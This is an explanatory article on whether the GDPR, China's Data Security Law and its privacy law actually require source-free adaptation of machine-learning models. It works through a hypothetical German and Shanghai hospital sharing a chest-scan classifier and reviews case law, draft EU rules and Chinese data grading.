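# Privacy regulation of training data and source-free learning: the GDPR and China's Data Security Law

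## The claim that privacy law leads to source-free learning

Source-free learning methods are machine-learning methods that adapt or reuse a trained model without its training data. They spread quickly after 2020, especially in image recognition and medical imaging. Researchers who develop them often argue that data-protection law prevents the original data from being transferred, so the model has to be adapted without them. Some cite specific laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and China's Data Security Law (DSL).

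Suppose hospital A, in Germany, trains a classifier on chest scans of its own patients, which its radiologists have labelled as healthy or diseased. Hospital B, in Shanghai, wants to use the classifier. Hospital B has a different make of scanner, whose images differ in contrast and noise, and nobody there has had time to label any scans. The classifier makes far more mistakes on hospital B's patients than it made in Germany.

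Hospital A's labelled scans are the source data, and hospital A is the source holder. Hospital B's unlabelled scans are the target data, and hospital B is the adapter. The classifier is less accurate on hospital B's scans because of domain shift, a difference between source and target data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines domain shift as a difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) in the new setting and in the training data, where x is a scan and y is its diagnosis. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. A new scanner causes covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, p(x), changes but the diagnosis that belongs to a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. If the disease is also more common among hospital B's patients, p(y) changes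 too, which is label shift. Hospital B may well face both, and without labels it will have trouble telling them apart.

Diagnostic models do lose accuracy at new hospitals, but the size of the loss varies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies that tested models both where they were developed and elsewhere. The median fall in AUC was only about 0.03. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector of neck fractures did much worse than that figure suggests. On an older group of trauma patients, it still caught about as many fractures, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 of every 100 patients without one. Six studies is a small sample, and the reviewers rate the fracture study lower because of how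 it selected patients. However, they also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data.

Kim, Lee and Cho (2026), in *Source-free domain adaptation for multi-institutional chest X-ray images*, tested something close to the invented case. They trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from one clinical site and ran it at six others. Its average F1 score at those six, which combines the share of sick patients it found with the share of its positive results that were correct, was 0.343 out of 1. Its AUC was a respectable 0.791, which means it still ranked patients in roughly the right order. But nearly all its scores had fallen below the cut-off of 0.5, so it classified almost everyone as healthy.

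### Adapting with and without the source data

Conventional domain adaptation deals with the shift by training on both sets of data together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation*, write the usual training goal as a sum of two terms, which in plainer notation is:

L = L_cls(source scans, source labels) + L_div(source features, target features)

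L is the loss, the number that training reduces. L_cls rises when the model misdiagnoses a German scan, so reducing it keeps the model good at diagnosis. L_div measures how far apart the two hospitals' scans are in the model's internal description of them, its "features". Reducing L_div makes the features of German and Chinese scans more alike, whichever scanner took them, so a diagnostic rule that works on the German scans is more likely to work on the Chinese ones.

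Both terms contain the source data. The features change at every step of training, so hospital A cannot compute its half once and send the result. The training computer has to read the German scans repeatedly. The ordinary set-up therefore involves bringing the two collections together, by sending hospital A's scans to Shanghai, hospital B's to Germany, or both to a third party.

Source-free adaptation removes that need. Yu and colleagues describe two stages. In pre-training, hospital A trains a model on its labelled scans, as it normally would. In adaptation, hospital B updates that model using only its own unlabelled scans. Because hospital B has no German scans and no labels for its Chinese ones, the update relies largely on the model's predictions for the new scans and on how those scans group together.

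Kim and colleagues adapted their detector in this way, and its average F1 score at the six sites rose from 0.343 to about 0.72. The AUC rose only from 0.791 to about 0.80, so adaptation had mostly shifted the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" and done little to improve the ranking of cases. This shift still matters a good deal for a screening programme, which has to decide whom to call back.

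| | Hospital A holds | Hospital B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | source data with labels; trained model | target data without labels |
| After conventional adaptation in Shanghai | source data with labels; trained model | target data; a copy of the source data with labels; adapted model |
| After source-free adaptation | source data with labels; trained model | target data; a copy of the trained model; adapted model |

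Fang, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call the arrangement in the table white-box, because hospital B receives the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. In the stricter black-box variant, hospital B receives only the model's answers, through an interface, and trains its own model from them, so the parameters stay in Germany. But if hospital A runs the interface on its own servers, hospital B has to send its scans there, and patient data cross the border in the other direction.

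### Related methods

Source-free adaptation is the main member of a loosely defined family of methods. Test-time adaptation also starts from a trained model and unlabelled target data, but it updates the model during use, as each batch of scans arrives. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing, since source-free adaptation trains on the target data before testing begins. Other researchers use the terms more freely, and Maharana and colleagues describe test-time adaptation itself as source-free. They also note a weakness particular to test-time adaptation, that early errors feed into later updates and accumulate.

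Data-free distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing one, using artificial inputs in place of the missing training data. It need not involve a new hospital or scanner. The early survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) covers both data-free distillation and source-free adaptation.

Continual learning trains one model on a series of tasks, usually with labels for each. Models tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, and a common remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them into later training. Continual learning without stored examples suits an organisation that is not allowed to keep last year's patient records, or does not want to.

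The last related setting is fine-tuning a model whose weights (its parameters) are public but whose training data are not. Anyone can train such a model further on their own data, which are often labelled. They are then working without the source data, whether or not they think of it that way. *SCAN* (2026) comes close to this with a shared model for brain scans, which hospitals adapt without retraining it or transferring any patient's scans. Classification improved greatly at several new sites, though pooling contributions across hospitals brought limited gains.

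### The three laws

The GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. It protects living people when their personal data is processed, and it also aims to support the free movement of such data. Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

The DSL, in force since September 2021, is a law on data security and state interests. It covers any record of information, whether or not the record concerns a person, according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an English translation from Stanford University's DigiChina project. Its first article mentions the rights of individuals and organisations alongside national sovereignty, security and development interests. Its special protections apply to "important data", which authorities list in catalogues according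 to the harm that misuse could do to the country, the economy or the public. China's privacy law is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) shows that its definition of personal information is close to the European one and excludes anonymised information, and that it treats medical information as sensitive. Under Article 53 of the DSL, anyone who handles personal information must also follow the rules specific to it. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) finds that, compared with the GDPR, the PIPL's requirements to keep data inside the country have a much stronger focus on national security.

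In the two-hospital case, the GDPR governs the source data from the start. The DSL governs data handling on the Chinese mainland, so it covers hospital B's own scans and would also cover the German scans once they arrived in Shanghai.

### The claim and its five premises

Researchers usually state the link between law and method in a sentence or two of an introduction, and the strength of the claim varies widely. *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models* (2025) makes a historical claim, that privacy "has led to the advent of" source-free adaptation. More often, papers describe an obstacle to using source data. *A Curriculum-style Self-training Approach for Source-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2021) says source data in some settings is "inaccessible due to data protection laws" and gives data for self-driving cars and face recognition as examples. Kim and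 colleagues write that privacy regulations make conventional approaches infeasible, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) says source X-rays are unavailable because of patient privacy regulations.

Maharana and colleagues are more cautious. They call joint access to both sets of data "often impractical", and cite the cost of transmission as well as regulation. *BrainRiem* (2026), on diagnosis from brain scans, mentions strict privacy constraints in medical collaborations, which could refer to a hospital's own policy as well as a statute. *VP-SFDA* describes an international collaboration in which privacy regulations restrict the data, almost exactly the situation of the two hospitals. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name both the GDPR and the DSL in a study of worn machine parts, *Source-free domain adaptation based on label reliability for cross-domain bearing fault diagnosis*.

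Behind all these sentences stands one argument, with five premises.

1. **The source data fall under the laws.** Hospital A's scans, which it can link to named patients, are an easy case. Much of the data in this research has nothing to do with patients, and some of it has nothing to do with people.

2. **The laws forbid or burden the reuse or transfer that conventional adaptation needs.** It makes a difference which. A hospital that faces a ban has no choice, whereas a hospital that faces contracts, assessments and delay can weigh them against the accuracy it would gain.

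3. **Models can be adapted well without the source data.** "Well" needs a yardstick. Kim and colleagues compare their adapted detector with the same detector before adaptation, and it wins easily on F1. Whether it would match a detector that had the source X-rays to hand during adaptation is a harder test.

4. **Passing on the model avoids the burden.** *Domain Adaptation without Source Data* (2020) takes this premise at full strength, promising that companies and governments "can be free of concern about privacy issues" with their labelled source data. *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models* contains the opposite warning, that there are techniques for reconstructing source samples from the trained model. If somebody in Shanghai could recover German patients' scans from the classifier, hospital A might have sent personal data after all.

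5. **This is why researchers developed the methods and why organisations use them.** Here the claim turns from what the law requires to what moved people to act.

Together, the first four premises would give hospital A a good legal reason to send its model rather than its scans, but they would not show that anyone invented source-free adaptation for that reason. The fifth premise could be true even if the fourth is false, because researchers can build a method in response to a law they have misread.

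Researchers also give reasons other than privacy for source-free learning. Fang and colleagues list three reasons why source data may be out of reach: privacy, the cost of storing and sending large datasets, and the computing power needed to train on them. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced SHOT, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues adapted, in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* They warn that existing methods "may violate the data privacy policy", but in the same paragraph they also argue from file size, which would matter even without a data law. One standard image collection takes up 7,885 megabytes, while the model trained on it takes up 173.

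## Which training data the laws cover

Hospital A's chest scans are clearly personal data. The laws' definitions determine whether they also cover the street scenes, satellite images and machine signals that other researchers use.

### Personal data under the GDPR

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, a person can be identifiable from a name, an identification number, location data, or features of their body, genes or social identity. In doubtful cases, the test in Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, is whether the controller (whoever decides why and how the data are processed) or anyone else has means they are reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. If not, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

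In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data-protection authorities, published draft guidelines on how to apply this test. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) break the test into two questions: whether the information relates to a natural person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

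Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. Taxi locations that a company collects only to plan better routes relate to the drivers through their effect if they also show when a driver takes a break. Data about objects can therefore become data about people, depending on how someone uses them.

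In the EDPB's reading, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given setting, so that one could treat them differently. This does not require a name. The draft gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many with dogs, but only one person with both, who is identified by that combination.

The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The EU Court of Justice has accepted that a means of identification does not count if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB interprets illegality narrowly. A contractual ban does not make identification illegal, and a statutory ban carries less weight if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also advises against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and identification can happen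 by accident. Depending on the case, the people to consider may include rogue employees, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

The draft proposes three practical criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer further facts from it. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail any of them need a closer look. The EDPB adds that re-identification is more likely to succeed when data have a separate record for each person, many measurements in each record, and fine resolution. Medical images have all of these features.

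### Coded data and *EDPS v SRB*

Hospitals that share scans for research usually replace the patients' names with codes and keep the list that links codes to names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Under Article 4(5), nobody can then link the data to a particular person without additional information, which the holder must store separately and protect. Data are anonymous when no one relevant to the assessment can realistically identify the person.

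Lawyers long disagreed about who must be able to identify the patients for coded scans to count as personal data. On a strict view, the scans remain personal data for everyone as long as the list linking codes to patients exists somewhere. On a relative view, they are personal data only for those who can realistically get the list or identify the patients in some other way.

The Court of Justice took the relative view on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular after the bank's resolution in June 2017, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB collected their comments and replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the names,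 as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them beforehand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that finding, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment.

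Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, picks out three rulings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view.
- The duty to inform people applies when the data are collected, so the collector's point of view decides.

The SRB could identify the authors when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the comments, even if Deloitte could not identify the authors.

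The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, reads the judgment as explicitly confirming the relative approach.

Suppose hospital A codes its scans, keeps the list linking codes to patients, and sends the coded scans to hospital B. The scans are still personal data for hospital A, whose patients are entitled to know who will receive them, but they may be anonymous for hospital B. The EDPB gives a very similar example, in which a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not in themselves identify anyone. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what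 the institute could find out. If the recipient only works on the hospital's instructions, however, it is a processor under the GDPR, and the data are personal for it too because the hospital can identify the patients. Hospital B wants a classifier for its own patients, so it would normally count as independent.

Hospital B could still lose this position. If it is reasonably likely to pass the scans to someone who can identify the patients, the EDPB regards them as personal data for hospital B as well. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the two are kept and handled separately. Removing the name from a scan does not change the image, so anyone who has another scan of the same patient with a name attached may be able to match the two.

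Under *EDPS v SRB*, whether the GDPR covers the source data depends on the party handling it. Replacing identifiers with codes does little to free the source holder from the regulation, but it may take the data outside the regulation for the party adapting the model.

### The Council's proposed rule on pseudonymised data

The EU is now negotiating whether to write this approach into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a narrower definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. As quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". Many national governments also opposed the change.

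The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the amendment is a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. The GDPR would apply again if that party passed the data to someone who can, and it would always apply to anyone who processes data on another's behalf.

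The article's number and content changed during the negotiations. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note, described an Article 29a that moved parts of the preamble into the articles and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents identification. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes the September compromise, which included the rule about an organisation that cannot identify the person.

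None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February, before the final negotiations begin. If the proposed article survived, it would mostly write the result of *EDPS v SRB* into the regulation, so Hospital B would be more certain of its legal position but would gain hardly any new freedom.

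### Ordinary, important and core data in China

Article 3 of the DSL covers any record of information, including both patient files and lists of machine settings. For almost any training set handled in mainland China, it is therefore more useful to ask which grade the data belong to than whether the law applies.

Article 21 of the DSL grades data by their importance to economic and social development, and by the harm that altering, destroying, leaking, or unlawfully obtaining or using them would do to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations. Important data receive special protection. Core data, which bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, receive stricter protection still. All other data are ordinary data, which are subject to the law's general security duties.

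The DSL does not define important data, but the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, do. The term covers data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked, altered or destroyed. Under GB/T 43697, a 2024 national standard on classifying and grading data, data that affect only one organisation or individual citizens are generally not important data. A single patient's scan would therefore normally be ordinary data under the DSL, however sensitive it is to the patient.

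A national coordination body directs the drafting of a catalogue of important data, and ministries and regional governments draw up more detailed catalogues for their own sectors and areas. Organisations must also identify and report any of their data that may be important. The authorities then confirm the classification and either notify the organisation of it or publish it. Since March 2024, an organisation applying the export rules has not had to treat its data as important unless the authorities have notified it or published the data as important.

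Some of the official lists are public. The clearest example is a set of rules on car data that several Chinese ministries issued in 2021. Under these rules, important data includes video and images from outside a vehicle that contain faces or number plates, traffic data from around military sites and government offices, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Free-trade zones, starting with Tianjin in 2024, publish lists of data that still need an export procedure. Since 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has required industrial companies to catalogue their important and core data and file the catalogues with the authorities. Article 21 does not oblige the authorities to publish their own catalogues, so a researcher outside a company may have no way to check whether a type of industrial data is listed.

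### Personal information in China

Article 4 of the PIPL defines personal information similarly to the GDPR. The PIPL also has a counterpart to pseudonymised data, which it calls de-identified information: information that does not identify a specific person without additional information.

For this purpose, the two laws differ most on anonymisation. Article 73 of the PIPL requires that the information cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored. The definition does not mention effort, cost or likelihood, or specify whose abilities count. On a literal reading, German scans with codes in place of names could be anonymous for hospital B under EU law but still be personal information under Chinese law, because hospital A can link the codes back to the patients. A Chinese regulator might read the article less strictly, but hospital B cannot count on this, since the PIPL applies to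 handling inside China whatever the patient's nationality.

Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or seriously endanger their safety or property. Its examples include biometric, medical and financial information and a person's movements, and it also covers all information on children under 14. The GDPR instead gives special protection to a closed list of categories in Article 9, which includes health data, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone, but not location.

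### Six kinds of training data

The table applies these definitions to the kinds of data that source-free researchers use or might use. The entries are for data that has not been anonymised.

| Training data | GDPR | PIPL | Likely grade under the DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photograph | Personal; specially protected once software uses it to recognise the person | Personal; sensitive when used for face recognition | Ordinary, though a very large or specialised collection could be important |
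| Coded hospital scan | Personal for the hospital with the list; possibly anonymous for an independent recipient | Personal and sensitive on a literal reading, even without the name | Ordinary for single patients; possibly important at population scale |
| Brain-signal recording | Personal if someone can link it to its subject; health data if it shows a medical condition | Personal on the same condition; sensitive if medical | As for the hospital scan |
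| Street video from cars | Personal wherever someone can single out a passer-by or a driver | Personal on much the same test | Important under the car rules if it shows faces or number plates |
| Satellite image | Usually not personal; may become so if someone uses it to assess a property owner | Usually not personal | Ordinary, unless its precision or the site shown makes it important |
| Vibration signal from a bearing | Not personal unless tied to a worker or owner | Not personal unless tied to a worker or owner | Ordinary, unless an authority has listed it |

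Street video is the clearest example of training data that both legal systems cover. *A Curriculum-style Self-training Approach for Source-Free Semantic Segmentation* used self-driving data to illustrate source data that the law makes inaccessible, and the example is a good one as far as coverage goes. The GDPR covers video from a camera car in Munich because viewers can single out the people in it, even without their names. Chinese rules class video from a camera car in Shanghai as "important data" if it shows faces or license plates. Blurring both removes that reason for the classification, but others remain, such as a view of a military site. Blurring faces may not be enough to take video outside the GDPR, because clothing, place and time can still single out a person.

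Brain recordings are harder to classify. A laboratory can easily publish the electrical signal from a person's scalp under a code, and a casual observer could not tell whose it is. But the signal consists of many measurements of one individual, the kind of record that the EDPB considers most exposed to re-identification. Identifying the subject would require a way to connect the recording to a person, such as a second recording of the same subject with a name attached. A hospital may have one, while a company that downloads the dataset probably does not. Under the relative approach, the GDPR could therefore apply to the file when the hospital holds it but not when the company does.

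Privacy law has little to do with satellite images, because a person is too small to distinguish at most resolutions. But a detailed image of a port or an air base could matter a great deal to a state, which is the concern behind China's data grades. If a researcher cites "privacy" as the reason for adapting a satellite-image model without its source data, the actual reason is probably security, a licence or file size.

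### The bearing-fault example

Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at a Chinese university laboratory for faults in petrochemical equipment, study rolling bearings, which let a machine's shaft turn smoothly. A classifier uses sensor recordings of the machine's vibration to detect whether a bearing is damaged. The domain shift comes from changes in the machine's operating conditions. Wu and colleagues write that source-free adaptation matters most where strict privacy protection is necessary, "as required by regulations such as" the GDPR and the DSL.

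Under the GDPR, the reasoning fails on the EDPB's question of whether the information relates to a person, because a vibration signal describes the state of a piece of steel. The signal could still relate to a person through its purpose or effect. In the EDPB's example, a car's service record relates to the mechanic if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Similarly, a factory could combine vibration logs with a shift roster to find out which operator wears out the machines, and the logs would then be personal data in that factory's hands. The training set for a fault classifier contains signals and fault types, and doesn't need the roster. If a factory keeps names or shift times with its signals, it can delete them before sharing without losing anything the classifier uses.

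It is a little less clear whether other sensors collect personal data. Wu and colleagues mention thermal images and acoustic signals as alternatives to vibration, and a thermal camera in a workshop may capture the worker beside the machine. Their method, however, uses vibration signals. The PIPL leads to the same result as the GDPR because it also covers only data about identifiable people.

The DSL covers the signals because they are records of information. But it does not make them private, and it has no general ban on giving ordinary data to another company. The law would be a serious obstacle only if the signals were important data. Under the ministry's industrial rules, this depends on the possible consequences of misuse, such as a threat to national security, serious damage to an industry's operations or a major accident. Misuse of signals from a laboratory test rig, where researchers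 damage bearings on purpose, is very unlikely to have any of these consequences. A continuous record from the compressors of a large refinery or the turbines of a power station could more plausibly qualify, because it could show an adversary how heavily the plant is loaded, when it is idle and which machine is about to fail.

Most factories fall somewhere between the test rig and the refinery. A record that would harm only the pump manufacturer that made it is generally not important data, according to the note in the 2024 standard. An authority could still list a type of industrial data as important, and the company would then have to follow the handling and export rules for important data. Wu and colleagues cite the DSL for privacy, the concern it has least to do with here, and do not argue that bearing signals are on any list.

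Trade secrecy explains factories' reluctance to share vibration data much better than privacy law does. Vibration logs can reveal how hard a company runs its machines, how often they break down and how well it maintains them. Competitors could learn from a bearing manufacturer's failure records where its product is weak. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. Chinese competition law protects trade secrets on similar conditions. A factory can therefore refuse to share its signals without relying on privacy law. It can also agree to share them for payment or under a confidentiality agreement without asking anyone whom the data describe, whereas a hospital has much less freedom with its patients' scans.

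EU law sometimes requires a company to share such signals. The 2023 Data Act requires companies that hold data from connected products, including industrial machines with sensors, to share it with the product's user and with third parties the user chooses. This includes trade secrets, provided that the recipients follow the agreed confidentiality measures. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus, would add a ground for refusal. A company could decline to disclose trade secrets if it demonstrated a high risk that entities under weaker legal regimes than the EU's, including those with adequate laws but poor enforcement, would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose them. It would have to give its reasons in writing and notify the authorities, and it could not routinely refuse an entire country.

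The draft shows that European governments take seriously the risk that machine data sent abroad will end up with a competitor. They treat it as a trade secrets issue, in a regulation separate from the GDPR. According to Cornelißen, Germany considered even the protection in the Council's October position too weak.

Wu and colleagues also cite the burden of storing and processing source data, a reason that applies to bearing signals regardless of the law. In their own experiments, though, they had access to the source data, since they trained the source model themselves on labelled signals before adapting it without those signals.

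## Reusing data for a new purpose

Hospital A took its chest scans to diagnose and treat patients. It now wants to train the classifier on them, and later to reuse them in conventional domain adaptation for hospital B's scanner. According to the second premise, the law forbids or burdens this. Part of the burden comes from sending scans to Shanghai. The rest would remain even if hospital B sent its scans to Germany instead, because the GDPR also restricts how an organisation uses data it already holds.

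### A legal basis for training

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Hospital A treats its patients under a contract or as a public task. Neither basis easily covers training a classifier, since a patient treated last year does not need a classifier built this year.

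Consent is the simplest legal basis for reusing the scans, but it takes the most work to obtain. The hospital would have to write to thousands of former patients, many of whom would not reply. If older or sicker patients replied less often, the training set would no longer represent the patients the classifier will be used on. Patients who agreed could also withdraw their consent later.

Legitimate interest does not require anyone's consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts it as a possible basis for developing an AI model, on three conditions. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override the developer's interest.

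A classifier for detecting lung disease easily meets the first condition. Whether hospital A meets the second depends on how many scans it uses and what it removes from them. The third is the hardest to meet, because it depends partly on what patients could reasonably expect. Their direct relationship with hospital A helps its case. But they came for treatment, and unless the hospital told them, few will have expected their scans to be used for training. If the patients' interests outweigh the hospital's, it can add safeguards, but only those beyond what the GDPR already requires will count.

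Many hospitals cannot rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, because Article 6 of the GDPR excludes public authorities from it when they perform their tasks. A hospital that counts as a public authority would need a public-interest basis in EU or national law.

### The extra rule for health data

Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The exception for diagnosis and treatment covers the original use of the scans, but it is a poor fit for training a tool for future patients, perhaps at another hospital. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so a hospital that meets all three of the EDPB's conditions still lacks permission to use the scans. It will usually need explicit consent or a research exception based on EU or national law.

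The rules also vary by country, because Article 9 of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for health data. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 allows hospitals to reuse patient data they already hold for medical research and quality assurance without asking for consent. They must replace names with codes, and anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows. They may not give the personal data to third parties as part of this reuse unless an exception applies, such as patient consent.

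This gives hospital A a strong legal reason to prefer source-free adaptation, since it may train on its scans but may not simply hand them to hospital B. The ban is in a German statute, so a paper that cites only the GDPR omits the most important rule here. A hospital in another member state may face a looser or stricter rule.

### The five-factor test

Article 5(1)(b) contains the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Consent to the new purpose settles the matter, as do certain laws, and scientific research counts as compatible if it has proper safeguards. In other cases the controller has to weigh five factors listed in Article 6(4):

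- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The Court of Justice considered this test in 2022 in a case about Digi, a Hungarian television and internet provider (C-77/21). After a server fault, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then failed to delete the copy after testing and repairs. A hacker got into the database and told the company. The Court looked for a specific and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and indicated that testing and repair were close enough to the customers' contracts because faults could harm the service they had paid for.

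The link between the original purpose and the new one is weaker for hospital A than for Digi. Treatment and training both involve finding disease in chest scans, and a regulator would certainly see a closer connection than if the hospital sold the scans to an insurer. But Digi's customers benefited from the repairs, while most of hospital A's past patients will never have a scan read by the classifier. Adapting the classifier for Shanghai weakens the link further, since the scans would then help another hospital's patients.

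The context does not settle the question either. Patients reveal their bodies to a hospital in confidence and often have little choice, which supports a narrow reading of what they accepted. But patients at a university hospital may well expect some research, particularly if the admission papers mention it, though hardly any would expect their scans to help adjust software for a scanner in China.

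The nature of the data counts against the hospital, since every scan is health data. The consequences are more favourable because training makes no decision about the patients whose scans it uses, so nobody's treatment or insurance changes. The main danger is a leak, which each additional copy makes more likely. Hospital A largely controls the last factor, safeguards, because it can code the scans, encrypt them, limit access and delete the training copy on time.

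Training inside hospital A therefore has a reasonable chance of passing, and a second use of the scans for hospital B has a smaller one. Article 6(4) does not weight the factors or present them as a complete list, so careful lawyers could disagree about either case. Recital 50 says that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis, but the ban in Article 9 still applies.

Other source data can avoid the compatibility test. If a car company records street video to train driving software, and says so, training is the original purpose. The company still needs a legal basis for filming passers-by, but it doesn't have to show that training is compatible with an earlier purpose. The obstacle is greatest for data collected for another reason, which includes most hospital archives.

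### Using no more data than necessary

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires, but it sets no maximum size for a training set. Hospital A can use 50,000 scans if it can show that 5,000 would give a noticeably worse classifier. It should remove whatever the classifier does not use, such as names and addresses, and can usually replace dates of birth with ages.

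Minimisation also affects the choice of method. Conventional adaptation uses the German scans a second time. If source-free adaptation gives nearly the same accuracy, hospital A will struggle to argue that this second use is necessary, because Recital 39 allows the processing of personal data only where other means could not reasonably achieve the purpose. So the legal burden in the second premise depends partly on the third premise, that models can be adapted well without the source data.

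Kim and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of their tuberculosis detector does not settle whether a hospital still needs the source X-rays. A lawyer would want to know how many more patients the detector would have found if it had also used them. If the number is large, hospital A has a good argument that it needs them.

### When only the model is left

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but other laws often set minimum ones. German radiation-protection law, for example, requires hospitals to keep the X-ray images of adults for ten years.

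Hospital A's training set is a separate copy of coded scans, resized for the classifier, each with a label that a radiologist has checked. The purpose of this copy may end when the hospital finishes training and testing. In the Digi case, the Court held that the company could not keep its test database after the tests and repairs, although it still lawfully held the same data in its main system. By the same reasoning, hospital A may have to delete the training set while the original scans stay in the clinical archive.

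If hospital A deletes its labelled training set, only the model is left in usable form. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner two years later and the classifier starts making mistakes. To adapt it conventionally, the hospital would have to rebuild the labelled set from the archive and justify the reuse again. After ten years, even the archive may be empty. Source-free adaptation would then be the practical choice, even though nobody had sent data to another hospital or across a border.

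This is a good legal explanation for missing source data, but it does not always apply. Hospital A may have sound reasons to keep the training set, such as investigating errors or retraining the classifier. Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage for research, and under the German Research Foundation's code of conduct, researchers should generally keep their data for ten years. Often the hospital sets the deletion date in its own retention plan and could have chosen a different one. Deleting the scans may not end its duties, since the EDPB does not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

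### Research as an easier route

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. It presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, allows longer storage, and lets national law permit the use of health data without consent. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, above all data minimisation. Researchers must use data that no longer identify people wherever that is enough for the project.

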